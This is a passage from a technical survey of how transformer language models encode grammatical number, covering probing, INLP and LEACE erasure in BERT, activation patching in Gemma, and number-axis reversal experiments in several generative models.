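The formula gives zero for the differences (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) if number and tense are independent, take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and account for all the variation. The covariance matrix then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by the inverse gives (0, 1.25), whose dot product with (1, 0) is zero.

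The formula turns an oblique code into an orthogonal one whenever the features are independent and there are enough dimensions. A right angle under this inner product therefore can't show whether the original code was oblique or orthogonal.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, each defined by word pairs, including 63 singular and plural nouns ("album", "albums") and 32 verbs with and without the third-person ending ("accept", "accepts"). For each pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto that average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part ("bus", "seats"), the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than 100,000 random pairs did. So "plural noun" has a consistent direction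 among the output vectors.

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but the verb concepts overlapped. Some of this overlap comes from how the word pairs are built. "Accepts" minus "accept" and "adding" minus "add" both subtract a base form, and if the base, "-s" and "-ing" forms had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5.

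Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also roughly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning, while the causal one still did. They suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that multiplying by an inverse covariance makes almost everything look orthogonal. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, the transformation could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. Made-up categories, such as "bleggs" for the letters "a", "b" and "c" and "rubes" for "d", "e" and "f", and made-up subtypes of bleggs would then show every right angle that the theory predicts. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions, but the result still holds approximately when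 there are many dimensions. In the experiments, words for joy scored near zero on a "sadness" axis, although opposites should score negative. Untrained random output vectors also gave right angles. This is a particular problem for grammatical number, because the transformation could hide whether "singular" and "plural" point in opposite directions.

### What normalization adds

The argument that angles are arbitrary applies to the final dot product. Inside a transformer, normalization layers limit which changes of coordinates can be made without affecting the model's output. A common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The divisor depends on the vector's Euclidean length, which rotations preserve. Stretching one coordinate changes that length by a factor that varies from token to token, and no fixed change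 to the weights can undo this.

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that the rotations described in the first section leave the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged. *KroQuant* (2026) checked this numerically with a random rotation in 64 dimensions, leaving out the effect of separate gains. Rotating a vector, normalizing it and rotating it back changed RMSNorm's result by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error. With LayerNorm, an older design that also subtracts the mean of the entries, the largest difference was 0.92.

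*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that RMSNorm's gains further restrict which rotations and reflections leave the model's output unchanged. If the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only ones allowed are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. Once the gains are absorbed into neighboring weights, any rotation or reflection is allowed. All of these changes preserve ordinary angles in the residual stream.

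Normalization also slightly favors orthogonal directions. In the earlier oblique code for "be", where number and tense had a cosine of 0.6, the stream had length 1.79 for "is" and 0.89 for "are". Dividing by these lengths turns exact number readings of −1 and 1 into −0.56 and 1.12, so the strength of the number signal depends on the tense. With orthogonal directions, the streams for all four forms have the same length. The effect would be smaller in a real stream, where many other features contribute to the length.

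*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent tends to represent independent concepts in nearly orthogonal directions, even though the training objective does not require it.

What an angle can show also depends on where it is measured. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose of that matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged. The angle between number and tense directions in the keys can therefore change without changing what the model computes. This transformation does not affect angles in the residual stream, but Yao and colleagues argue that even there, researchers should check that an angle recurs across training runs before drawing general conclusions from it.

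### Measurements that would discriminate better

Three measurements are more informative than a single angle. The table gives the predicted results if grammatical number has an orthogonal direction, if it has an oblique but independent direction, and if it shares its dimension with other features in superposition.

| Measurement | Orthogonal | Oblique | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines between number and all other features | All near 0, below the random level | Some may be large | Typically at least 1/√*d*, with a few much larger |
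| Change in other features' best linear readings after an edit along number's written direction | None | None | Small changes in many readings |
| Loss of rank when number is removed from the full set of features | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial set of 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. They measured superposition by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature. The average was about 0.15, roughly four times the typical cosine of a random pair. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have a similar average if it held a billion features.

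The sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the other features is even more informative. For a random direction among these 16,384, the sum is about 21, though most of the individual values are tiny. For a direction orthogonal to the rest, it is 0. The toy-model measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself would be 0.045 for the random direction and 1 for the orthogonal one. However, the calculation needs a nearly complete list of the model's features, because 27 concepts in 4,096 dimensions could all be orthogonal to each other whether or not the model uses superposition.

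An experimenter can test an edit for side effects by moving a word's vector from singular to plural and checking whether a probe's readings of tense, gender and unrelated features change. Klerings and colleagues use a measure of this kind called selectivity, which is the share of outputs in which steering succeeded, the text did not degenerate, and a probe still assigned the same label to the property they had not steered. This measure can miss small overlaps because a label changes only when a reading crosses a threshold. The raw readings would show those overlaps. The test should also include rare features, because superposition predicts most of the interference there.

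The edit must also follow the written direction, not the probe's weights. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe vector moved probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. A method that corrects for the mismatch between the two kinds of direction moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". A side effect is therefore evidence of superposition only if a poor choice of vector can't explain it.

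They also measured changes in the model's full output probabilities. The 2023 tests had compared pairs of words, such as "queen" and "king", and the ratio of their probabilities can stay the same while both words become less likely.

The rank of a set of directions is the number of dimensions they span. If removing the direction for grammatical number lowers the rank by one, no combination of the other features' directions can reproduce it, and an exact reading direction for number exists. If the rank stays the same, no such direction exists. Singular and plural have to count as one feature in this test, because removing only one would leave the other on the same axis. Yao and colleagues list exact rank among the quantities that stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates, so the test avoids the dispute about inner products.

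The rank test is hard to apply in practice because estimated directions contain noise, and a few hundred noisy vectors in 4,096 dimensions will almost always be linearly independent. Garg and colleagues show that far more features than dimensions can all be read with small errors, so a probe that recovers number almost perfectly cannot replace the rank test and does not prove that number has a dimension of its own.

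## Probing and erasing grammatical number

Much of the early work on how transformers store number used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Given a sentence with one or more words replaced by a mask token, BERT predicts those words from the text on both sides. Today's language models predict each token only from the text before it, and most are far larger than the BERT in these experiments, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional stream. The results therefore describe an older kind of model, but they are unusually complete because two groups tested whether BERT relies on the directions that probes find.

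### Linear probes

To build a linear probe for number, researchers run a model on sentences whose nouns are all labeled singular or plural, and record each noun's residual stream vector at one layer. Without changing the model, they fit a logistic regression to predict the labels from these vectors, as in the previous section. The regression's weights are a reading direction. High accuracy on new sentences shows that a linear decoder can recover number at that layer.

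A probe can score well even if the residual stream has no general "plural" direction. "Keys" is plural in every sentence, so the probe can simply memorize each word's label. With 768 weights and a constant, it can usually fit any labels for up to 769 different vectors. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers check for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label and measure how well the same kind of probe learns those labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes instead predicting the model's vectors from word identities and grammatical labels together. If leaving out the labels makes the predictions no worse, the labels add nothing beyond the word identities.

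High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report that a probe on BERT's final layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when they erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing the property hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, a newer model. A linear decoder could often recover which broader category a word belongs to, but the directions it found only weakly controlled the model's word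 predictions.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove gender bias from word vectors. For number, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for number, with weights θ.
2. Multiply every vector by the projector P = I − θθᵀ/‖θ‖², which removes the component along θ.
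3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again. Repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commoner number.
4. Apply all the projections to the stream while the model runs, and measure how its predictions change.

For example, if θ is (0.6, 0.8) and the stream is (3, 1), their dot product is 2.6. The projector subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with θ is zero. The nullspace in the name is the set of all vectors with this property.

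The earlier oblique code for "be" shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. Its stream is (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*), where *a* is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and *b* is 1 for past and −1 for present. A good probe for number uses the direction (1, −0.75). Removing that direction leaves only the component along (0.6, 0.8), which equals 0.6*a* + *b*. Its value is −1.6 for "is", −0.4 for "are", 0.4 for "was" and 1.6 for "were". A second probe that labels everything above 1 as plural still classifies three of the four forms correctly. Removing that probe's direction leaves nothing. INLP has then removed two directions to erase a property the model encoded along one, and it has also erased tense.

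INLP makes each new probe orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the orthogonal "number directions" it produces are not evidence that the model itself uses orthogonal directions. It also removes only what a linear decoder can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

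### Where BERT stores number, and when it moves

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied INLP to BERT, using the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg collected. They masked the verb in each sentence and checked whether BERT gave the correct form, such as "goes", a higher probability than the wrong one, "go". BERT can't do this reliably without information about the subject's number. So if erasing a probe's directions leaves BERT's accuracy unchanged, BERT was not relying on those directions at that point.

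They trained separate probes at every layer for nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs (the stream of the mask token in the verb's place) and a mixture. The probes recovered number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs at every layer, including layer 0, the initial lookup. The mask token starts with the same vector whatever verb it replaces, so its stream contained no information about number at layer 0. It gained nearly all of this information over the first seven layers.

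Lasri and colleagues then compared the probes' weight vectors. The noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly orthogonal in later layers. At the lowest layer, a probe trained on verbs systematically gave the wrong answer for nouns. They suggest that this comes from tokens like "hit", which is singular as a noun and plural as a verb. English spelling may also contribute, since "-s" marks the plural on nouns ("keys") and the singular on verbs ("goes"). The probes for masked and visible verbs were only weakly aligned in the early layers, but strongly aligned from layer 6 on.

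Erasing number showed which of these directions BERT needed. The table gives the number of directions that INLP removed at selected layers, and the resulting drop in agreement accuracy in percentage points:

| Layer | Noun directions removed | Drop | Masked-verb directions removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
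| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at any other layer, so the damage came from removing the number directions specifically. Erasing number from the noun hurt performance only up to layer 8, while erasing it from the masked verb hurt performance only from layer 9 on. After an erasure from the verb before layer 9, BERT could presumably copy number from other tokens again. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8.

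They also applied the projectors for each part of speech to the other. Removing the verb or masked-verb directions from the noun did not hurt agreement, and neither did removing the noun directions from the masked verb. BERT therefore relies on different directions for noun number and verb number.

They traced how number information travels from the subject to the verb by setting attention weights to zero in all 12 heads over a range of layers. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect. Stopping the verb from attending to the subject in layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10%, while stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40%, with the largest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information must therefore have reached the verb through other tokens. This is less direct than the route Solinsky and Pakhomov propose for generative models, in which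 one attention head copies number straight from the subject.

### How many dimensions number takes

INLP had to remove between 17 and 70 directions to erase grammatical number from nouns, and between 1 and 44 to erase it from masked verbs. The count of 1 is from layer 0, where the mask token contained no information about number to erase. These counts seem at first to contradict the idea that number is encoded in one direction.

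They don't, because the counts depend on the method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, exactly when all the classes have the same mean vector. For a property with two values, it is enough to remove the difference between the two means, which is a single direction. The best way to do this is

new vector = x − [s · Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (s · Σ⁻¹s)] s

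where s is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction in brackets estimates how much of s the vector contains by using a reading direction, and the formula then subtracts that amount along s, the estimated written direction. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the whole component along s. On the code for "be", the three methods give:

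| Method | Stream afterwards | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, first round | (0.6*a* + *b*) × (0.6, 0.8) | Tense mixed with some number |
| Mean projection | (0, 0.8*b*) | Tense, but weaker |
| LEACE | (0.6*b*, 0.8*b*) | Tense exactly as the model wrote it |

LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and still had not fully erased them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection erased gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) confirms that LEACE never removes more than one direction for a two-valued concept.

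Removing INLP's extra directions can also damage the model in itself. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased fine-grained part-of-speech tags from BERT. INLP had to remove 765 directions from a 768-dimensional stream, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 15%. But removing 765 random directions reduced it to 5%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. Mean projection removed only 45 directions and reduced accuracy to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. Lasri and colleagues removed at most 70 directions, and removing random directions did almost no harm, so this objection doesn't affect their main result.

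INLP's count of directions can also be too low. Suppose a model encodes number along (1, 0) for animals and along (0, 1) for tools, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. A probe along (1, 1) classifies both correctly. After INLP removes that direction, plural animals and singular tools both lie at (0.5, −0.5), while singular animals and plural tools both lie at (−0.5, 0.5). No linear probe for number can then beat chance, so INLP stops after one direction, even though the model uses two. A decoder that is also given the word's category, animal or tool, can still recover its number.

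LEACE's single direction is not evidence that BERT encodes number along one direction either, because LEACE's theorem applies to any two-valued property, however the model stores it. We therefore cannot infer how many directions BERT uses to encode number from this result or from the 70-direction result.

### Reversing number

Erasing number shows only how BERT behaves without it. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) tried to make BERT treat singular subjects as plural and vice versa. They masked the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to "is" and "are".

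They ran INLP on 4,000 vectors from the subject's position and kept the first *k* directions, b₁ to b*ₖ*, each with length 1. These span what they call the number subspace. If λ*ⱼ* is the dot product of the stream h with b*ⱼ*, the edited stream is

h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ*ₖ*b*ₖ*)

With α = 1, this erases the subspace, as INLP does. With α = 2, it changes the sign of every λ*ⱼ*, which reflects the vector to the other side. With α = 5, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes −2, so the edit reverses the number signal and makes it four times as strong. The experiments used subspaces of 2, 4 and 8 dimensions and α values of 2, 3 and 5. The largest setting of each had the strongest effect, and smaller values gave the same pattern.

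Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of sentences. After the edit to every token at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. If the edit had only destroyed the information, about half the choices would have been wrong. Results were similar for 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting weights. In one comparable earlier study, the largest effect was a drop of no more than 35 points.

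Editing only the subject at layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving 57.5% of the choices correct, because some sentences contain a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and editing it in layers 0 to 6 reversed nearly every choice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. For these sentences, editing the subject, alone or together with "admires", had no effect. By the middle layers, BERT had spread the subject's number to other tokens.

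In layers 10 to 12, even editing every token had no effect when the number subspace was computed from subjects. When Hao and Linzen computed the subspace from the main verb's position and edited that token at layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. This agrees with the erasure results of Lasri and colleagues, in which number information mattered at the masked verb rather than at the noun after layer 8.

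They also looked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs. The edit did not make BERT any worse at predicting these words, whereas the same operation on a random 8-dimensional subspace multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts, by about 53. An oblique code could also pass this test, so the result does not establish that number is orthogonal to everything else. The size of the edit depends on the λ values, which come from reading directions. An exact reading direction for number gives zero for a word without number, even when the written directions overlap, so the edit would not change that word. A more demanding test would edit nouns and check whether their other properties had changed.

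### Whether noun number and verb number are orthogonal

Lasri and colleagues describe BERT's encodings of number in nouns and verbs as orthogonal. This supports the orthogonal account less than it seems to.

The angles are between probe weights, which are reading directions. The written directions could have quite different angles, as the examples in the previous section showed. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would also have a cosine near zero by chance. The roughly opposite directions in the first six layers are harder to attribute to chance, but they are not orthogonal.

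The cross-erasure test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing angles. It rules out a single code that nouns and verbs share, but it can miss considerable overlap. If the noun direction had a cosine of −0.6 with a verb direction, erasing the verb direction would leave 64% of the noun's number signal, with the correct sign. This may be why erasing the verb directions from nouns did no harm even in the early layers, where the two overlapped. Unrelated codes would also pass the test, because 22 random directions out of 768 contain on average only about 3% of the squared length of any given vector, and 70 contain about 9%.

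BERT also has no obvious need for orthogonality here. The number of "keys" is in the stream of "keys", and the number of the missing verb is in that of the mask token. Since each token has its own vector, BERT could write both numbers along the same direction without interference. Orthogonal directions would help only where one stream has to hold both numbers, as at "cabinet" in a generative model. BERT may use different directions because it learns the initial vectors of nouns and verbs separately, and because different layers read them.

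The separation is also incomplete. A single probe trained on the mixture read number perfectly from nouns, verbs and masked verbs. This would happen if noun number lay along (1, 0) and verb number along (0, 1), because a probe along (1, 1) would read both. When Lasri and colleagues erased the mixed probe's directions, agreement suffered if they erased them at the noun but was hardly affected if they erased them at the masked verb. The fact that one probe can read both therefore doesn't mean that BERT reads them the same way.

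The experiment establishes that BERT encodes number in more than one feature. It didn't test whether any of these features is orthogonal to tense, or to the thousands of unrelated features in the residual stream.

### Properties that a model stores but may not use

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied unused information in networks small enough to examine closely. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Two related quantities are depth, the number of open brackets, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

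Probes recovered depth and distance from a 64-dimensional stream, though not very accurately. Their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance. Erasing the depth direction had little effect on the model's accuracy. Erasing an 8-dimensional subspace for distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing 8 random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. But blocking attention from the closing bracket to the matching opening one lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by 97 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

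They repeated part of the study with subject-verb agreement. The same kind of model read artificial sentences with one subject, up to three phrases containing other nouns, and a final marker where it had to give the verb's number. The model was right more than 99% of the time, and a probe recovered the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the final marker to the subject in the second layer reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The fourth model also sent some of the information through the first layer, and it failed when they blocked attention in both layers.

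Sharma and colleagues describe this as the same gap between what a probe can find and what a model uses. Their evidence does not show such a gap for number itself. They report no experiment that erased the number directions, and the model could not do the task when the connection was blocked, so that connection evidently carried the subject's number.

The bracket results also need qualifying, because the model did use the probe's directions for something. When Sharma and colleagues removed them only from the vectors that compute attention, attention to the matching bracket fell sharply. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects more generally that erasing one direction often doesn't erase the property. If a model stores the same value *y* in two coordinates, as (*y*, *y*), removing the first leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can recover *y* from the second. In small models that had learned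 to report bracket depth, a new probe recovered depth perfectly after Jiang removed the first probe's direction. Removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random ones eliminated 4%.

This doesn't refute the claim about depth, because Jiang's models had to output depth and the models of Sharma and colleagues did not. It does mean that a new probe must fail to find the property before a harmless erasure counts as evidence that the model doesn't use it. INLP includes that check, since it keeps erasing until new probes fail.

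### What later models confirm

Experiments on generative models have confirmed the central BERT result, that agreement depends on a linear code for number that an experimenter can reverse. They also suggest that the code can have fewer dimensions than Hao and Linzen's eight. Schiffman reversed agreement in six generative models by flipping activations along a single axis, which is nearly Hao and Linzen's formula with *k* = 1 and α = 2. However, Schiffman measures from the average activation, while Hao and Linzen measure from zero, which swaps singular and plural only if zero lies between them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head, which passes number on through a one-dimensional channel.

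## Directions for number, tense and aspect in generative models

In a generative model, information about the subject's number has to reach the token just before the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, identified the parts of Gemma 2B that pass this information along and the direction that encodes it.

### Tracing number with activation patching

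They used pairs of English sentence openings that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The executive that embarrassed…" and "The executives that embarrassed…". The model should continue the first with "has" and the second with "have". They compared the two verbs' logits, which are the scores a model gives candidate words before converting those scores to probabilities.

To find where the model carries number, they used activation patching:

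1. Run the model on the singular version and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the plural version, but replace one vector, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the logit of "has" rises relative to that of "have".

Suppose the logit of "has" minus that of "have" is 3 in the singular run and −3 in the plural run. If replacing one head's output in the plural run with its output from the singular run moves the difference from −3 to 1, that head carries much of the information about number. Unlike the erasure experiments on BERT, this method doesn't require estimating a direction first, and the replacement vector is one the model produced for a real sentence.

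In early layers, patching the residual stream at the subject noun was enough to change the verb. The information reached the last token mainly through attention in layer 13. Head 7 of that layer had the largest effect, followed by head 4 of layer 17. Another head in layer 17 pushed the prediction towards the wrong verb.

The route is less direct than the one Solinsky and Pakhomov proposed, in which a head attends to the subject and copies its number. Head 4 of layer 17 attends mostly to the subject noun, but head 7, which is more important, attends broadly across the sentence. Patching also showed that the tokens "that" and "embarrassed" acquire the subject's number in the middle layers. Head 7 may therefore get number partly from such tokens, much as BERT spreads number to other tokens before it reaches the verb.

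### The neurons that read the direction

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then applied principal component analysis to the outputs of head 7 to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. The first component clearly separated singular subjects from plural ones. They conclude that the head writes number in a one-dimensional subspace.

MLPs in layers 13 to 16 take this signal as input and account for most of the direct effect on the verb. Most of layer 13's effect came from one neuron, number 2069. The dot product of head 7's output with that neuron's input weights was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. A positive value of the neuron promotes "are" and "were", and a negative value promotes "is", "has" and "was".

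A ReLU neuron could not do this, because its output is never negative. Gemma's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream x:

value = g(x · w₁) × (x · w₂)

Here g is an activation function similar to ReLU, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. The second factor can be positive or negative, so one neuron can handle both singular and plural. This part of Gemma therefore treats them as opposite values of one feature rather than as two features.

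The neuron does not separate singular from plural perfectly, since its negative values promote the English singulars but also a few plural verbs from other languages, such as the Italian "sembrano" ("they seem").

The principal component is weak evidence by itself that number occupies only one dimension. The sentence pairs differ only in number, so number is likely to dominate the variation whatever else the head can write. Changing the model's behavior by intervening along that direction is a stronger test.

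### The same direction in Spanish

For this test they built similar sentence pairs in Spanish, and patching identified the same important heads as in English. They then added a multiple of the direction they had found with English sentences to head 7's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. On average, this made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, so the direction represents number in both languages.

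The other likely next words changed little. In the paper's example, the ten most likely words before the edit included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue". Afterwards, the plural forms "son" and "eran" appeared instead, while common words such as "de", "se" and "en" stayed on the list. But a list of ten common words can't show small changes to rare features.

Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but fully reversed it only with plural subjects.

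These experiments are good evidence that one direction encodes one property, at least in Gemma models and for these sentence types. They don't show whether that direction is orthogonal to the directions for other properties, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not estimate those.

### One axis in six models

Schiffman looked for a number axis in a wider range of models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 9 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The 1,200 prompts all contained an attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets", and half began with "In the past," to vary the tense. Schiffman scored each prompt by

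*f* = logit(are) + logit(were) − logit(is) − logit(was)

The method, called algorithmic core extraction, finds directions along which the stream both varies between prompts and affects *f*. It measures the effect with the gradient, which lists how much *f* changes for a small change in each entry of the last token's stream. If the gradient w is the same for every prompt, the method gives a single axis q, proportional to

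Cov(h) w

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the streams. For example, suppose three entries vary independently with variances 9, 4 and 0, and the gradient is (0, 1, 5). The first entry varies most but has no effect on the verb. The third would have a large effect but never varies. The product is (0, 4, 0), so the axis is the second entry. Principal component analysis would have picked the first, and the gradient alone points mostly along the third.

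The gradient is a reading direction, and multiplying it by the covariance gives an estimate of a written direction. Schiffman proves that when w is the least-squares readout of the singular and plural labels, multiplying w by the covariance gives exactly the difference between the two class means. The axes found in the six models were close to that difference, with a cosine of 0.92.

When the gradient varies between prompts, the method can find several axes, which it ranks by strength. In five of the models, the squared strength of the first axis was 40 to 531 times that of the second. In GPT-2 Large the ratio was in the billions, but only because Schiffman extracted the axis just before the final linear step, where the gradient is the same for every prompt and there can be only one axis.

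The same effect may have contributed to the results for the other models. Schiffman chose the layer where flipping the axis had the most effect, which was always near the end (layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1, for example). With few layers left and the same four verbs in every score, the gradient probably varies little. One axis could then dominate even if number occupied several dimensions in earlier layers.

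The method doesn't always find a single axis. Schiffman also studied how the same models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For that task, the method found between 7 and 21 dimensions at the last token. But the names in the score changed from prompt to prompt, which would tend to make the gradient vary more.

### Keeping, removing and flipping the axis

Schiffman tested each axis by changing the stream in three ways: keeping only the component along the axis, removing that component, or reversing it. If q has length 1 and μ is the average stream, the reversal is

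h̃ = h − 2[(h − μ) · q] q

For example, let q be (0.6, 0.8), μ be (1, 1) and h be (2, 3). Then h − μ is (1, 2), whose dot product with q is 2.2, so h is 2.2 above the average along q. Subtracting 4.4q from h gives (−0.64, −0.52), which is 2.2 below the average.

The table shows, to two decimal places, the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher *f* than a randomly chosen singular one. A value of 1 means the plural prompt always gets the higher *f*, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the singular prompt always does.

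| Model | Unedited | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Reversing the axis made every model almost always prefer the wrong verb. More surprisingly, removing it gave values well below the roughly 0.5 expected if the axis held all the information about number that affects the verb. The attractors are a likely reason. Each has the opposite number from the subject, so any remaining signal from the attractor favors the wrong verb. This would also explain why the models did better when Schiffman kept only the axis.

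If so, the residual stream at the last token encodes the subject's number and the attractor's number along at least partly different directions. Another possible explanation is that removing an axis also removes part of any other signals that overlap with it. The scores in the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

The edit also had side effects. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Their combined probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the edit took 0.19 from other words instead of only swapping the probabilities of the two verbs.

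Schiffman also reversed the axis while the models wrote longer texts. GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Llama-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", although "has" and "have" were not among the verbs that defined the axis. Agreement errors also appeared in other word classes, which Schiffman takes as evidence that the axis represents grammatical number in general. Some of these errors may instead have followed from earlier wrong verbs, because a model predicts each word from the text it has already written.

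We can't learn much about orthogonality from how fluent these texts are, because Schiffman designed the edit to limit damage to other words. Schiffman applied it only when "is", "are", "was" and "were" together had enough probability, and made it just strong enough to reverse the preference.

Prompts also fell in similar positions along different models' axes. Schiffman found that these positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for the number of the subject and the attractor, so even prompts that match in both are ordered somewhat similarly from singular to plural across models.

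Like the Gemma experiments, this is evidence that the model encodes one property along one direction, in this case mostly in the last layers. Schiffman did not measure the angle between the number axis and the direction of any other property.

### A clean axis in a crowded vector

A model can have a clean, one-dimensional number axis and still use superposition in the rest of the same vector. Suppose a stream with three dimensions has four features:

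- number: (1, 0, 0)
- chess: (0, 1, 0)
- cooking: (0, −0.5, 0.87)
- weather: (0, −0.5, −0.87)

There are more features than dimensions, but only the last three interfere with one another. Number has its own dimension, so reversing that axis would change no other feature, and the model would pass all of Schiffman's tests.

It would probably pass even if number took part in the superposition. If "chess" were instead written along (0.1, 0.99, 0), a passage about chess would shift the number reading by only 0.1. Readings of 1 and −1 would become 1.1 and −0.9, which still have the right signs. Reversing the number of a plural word would also change its chess reading from 0.1 to −0.1, but checking verbs would not reveal this.

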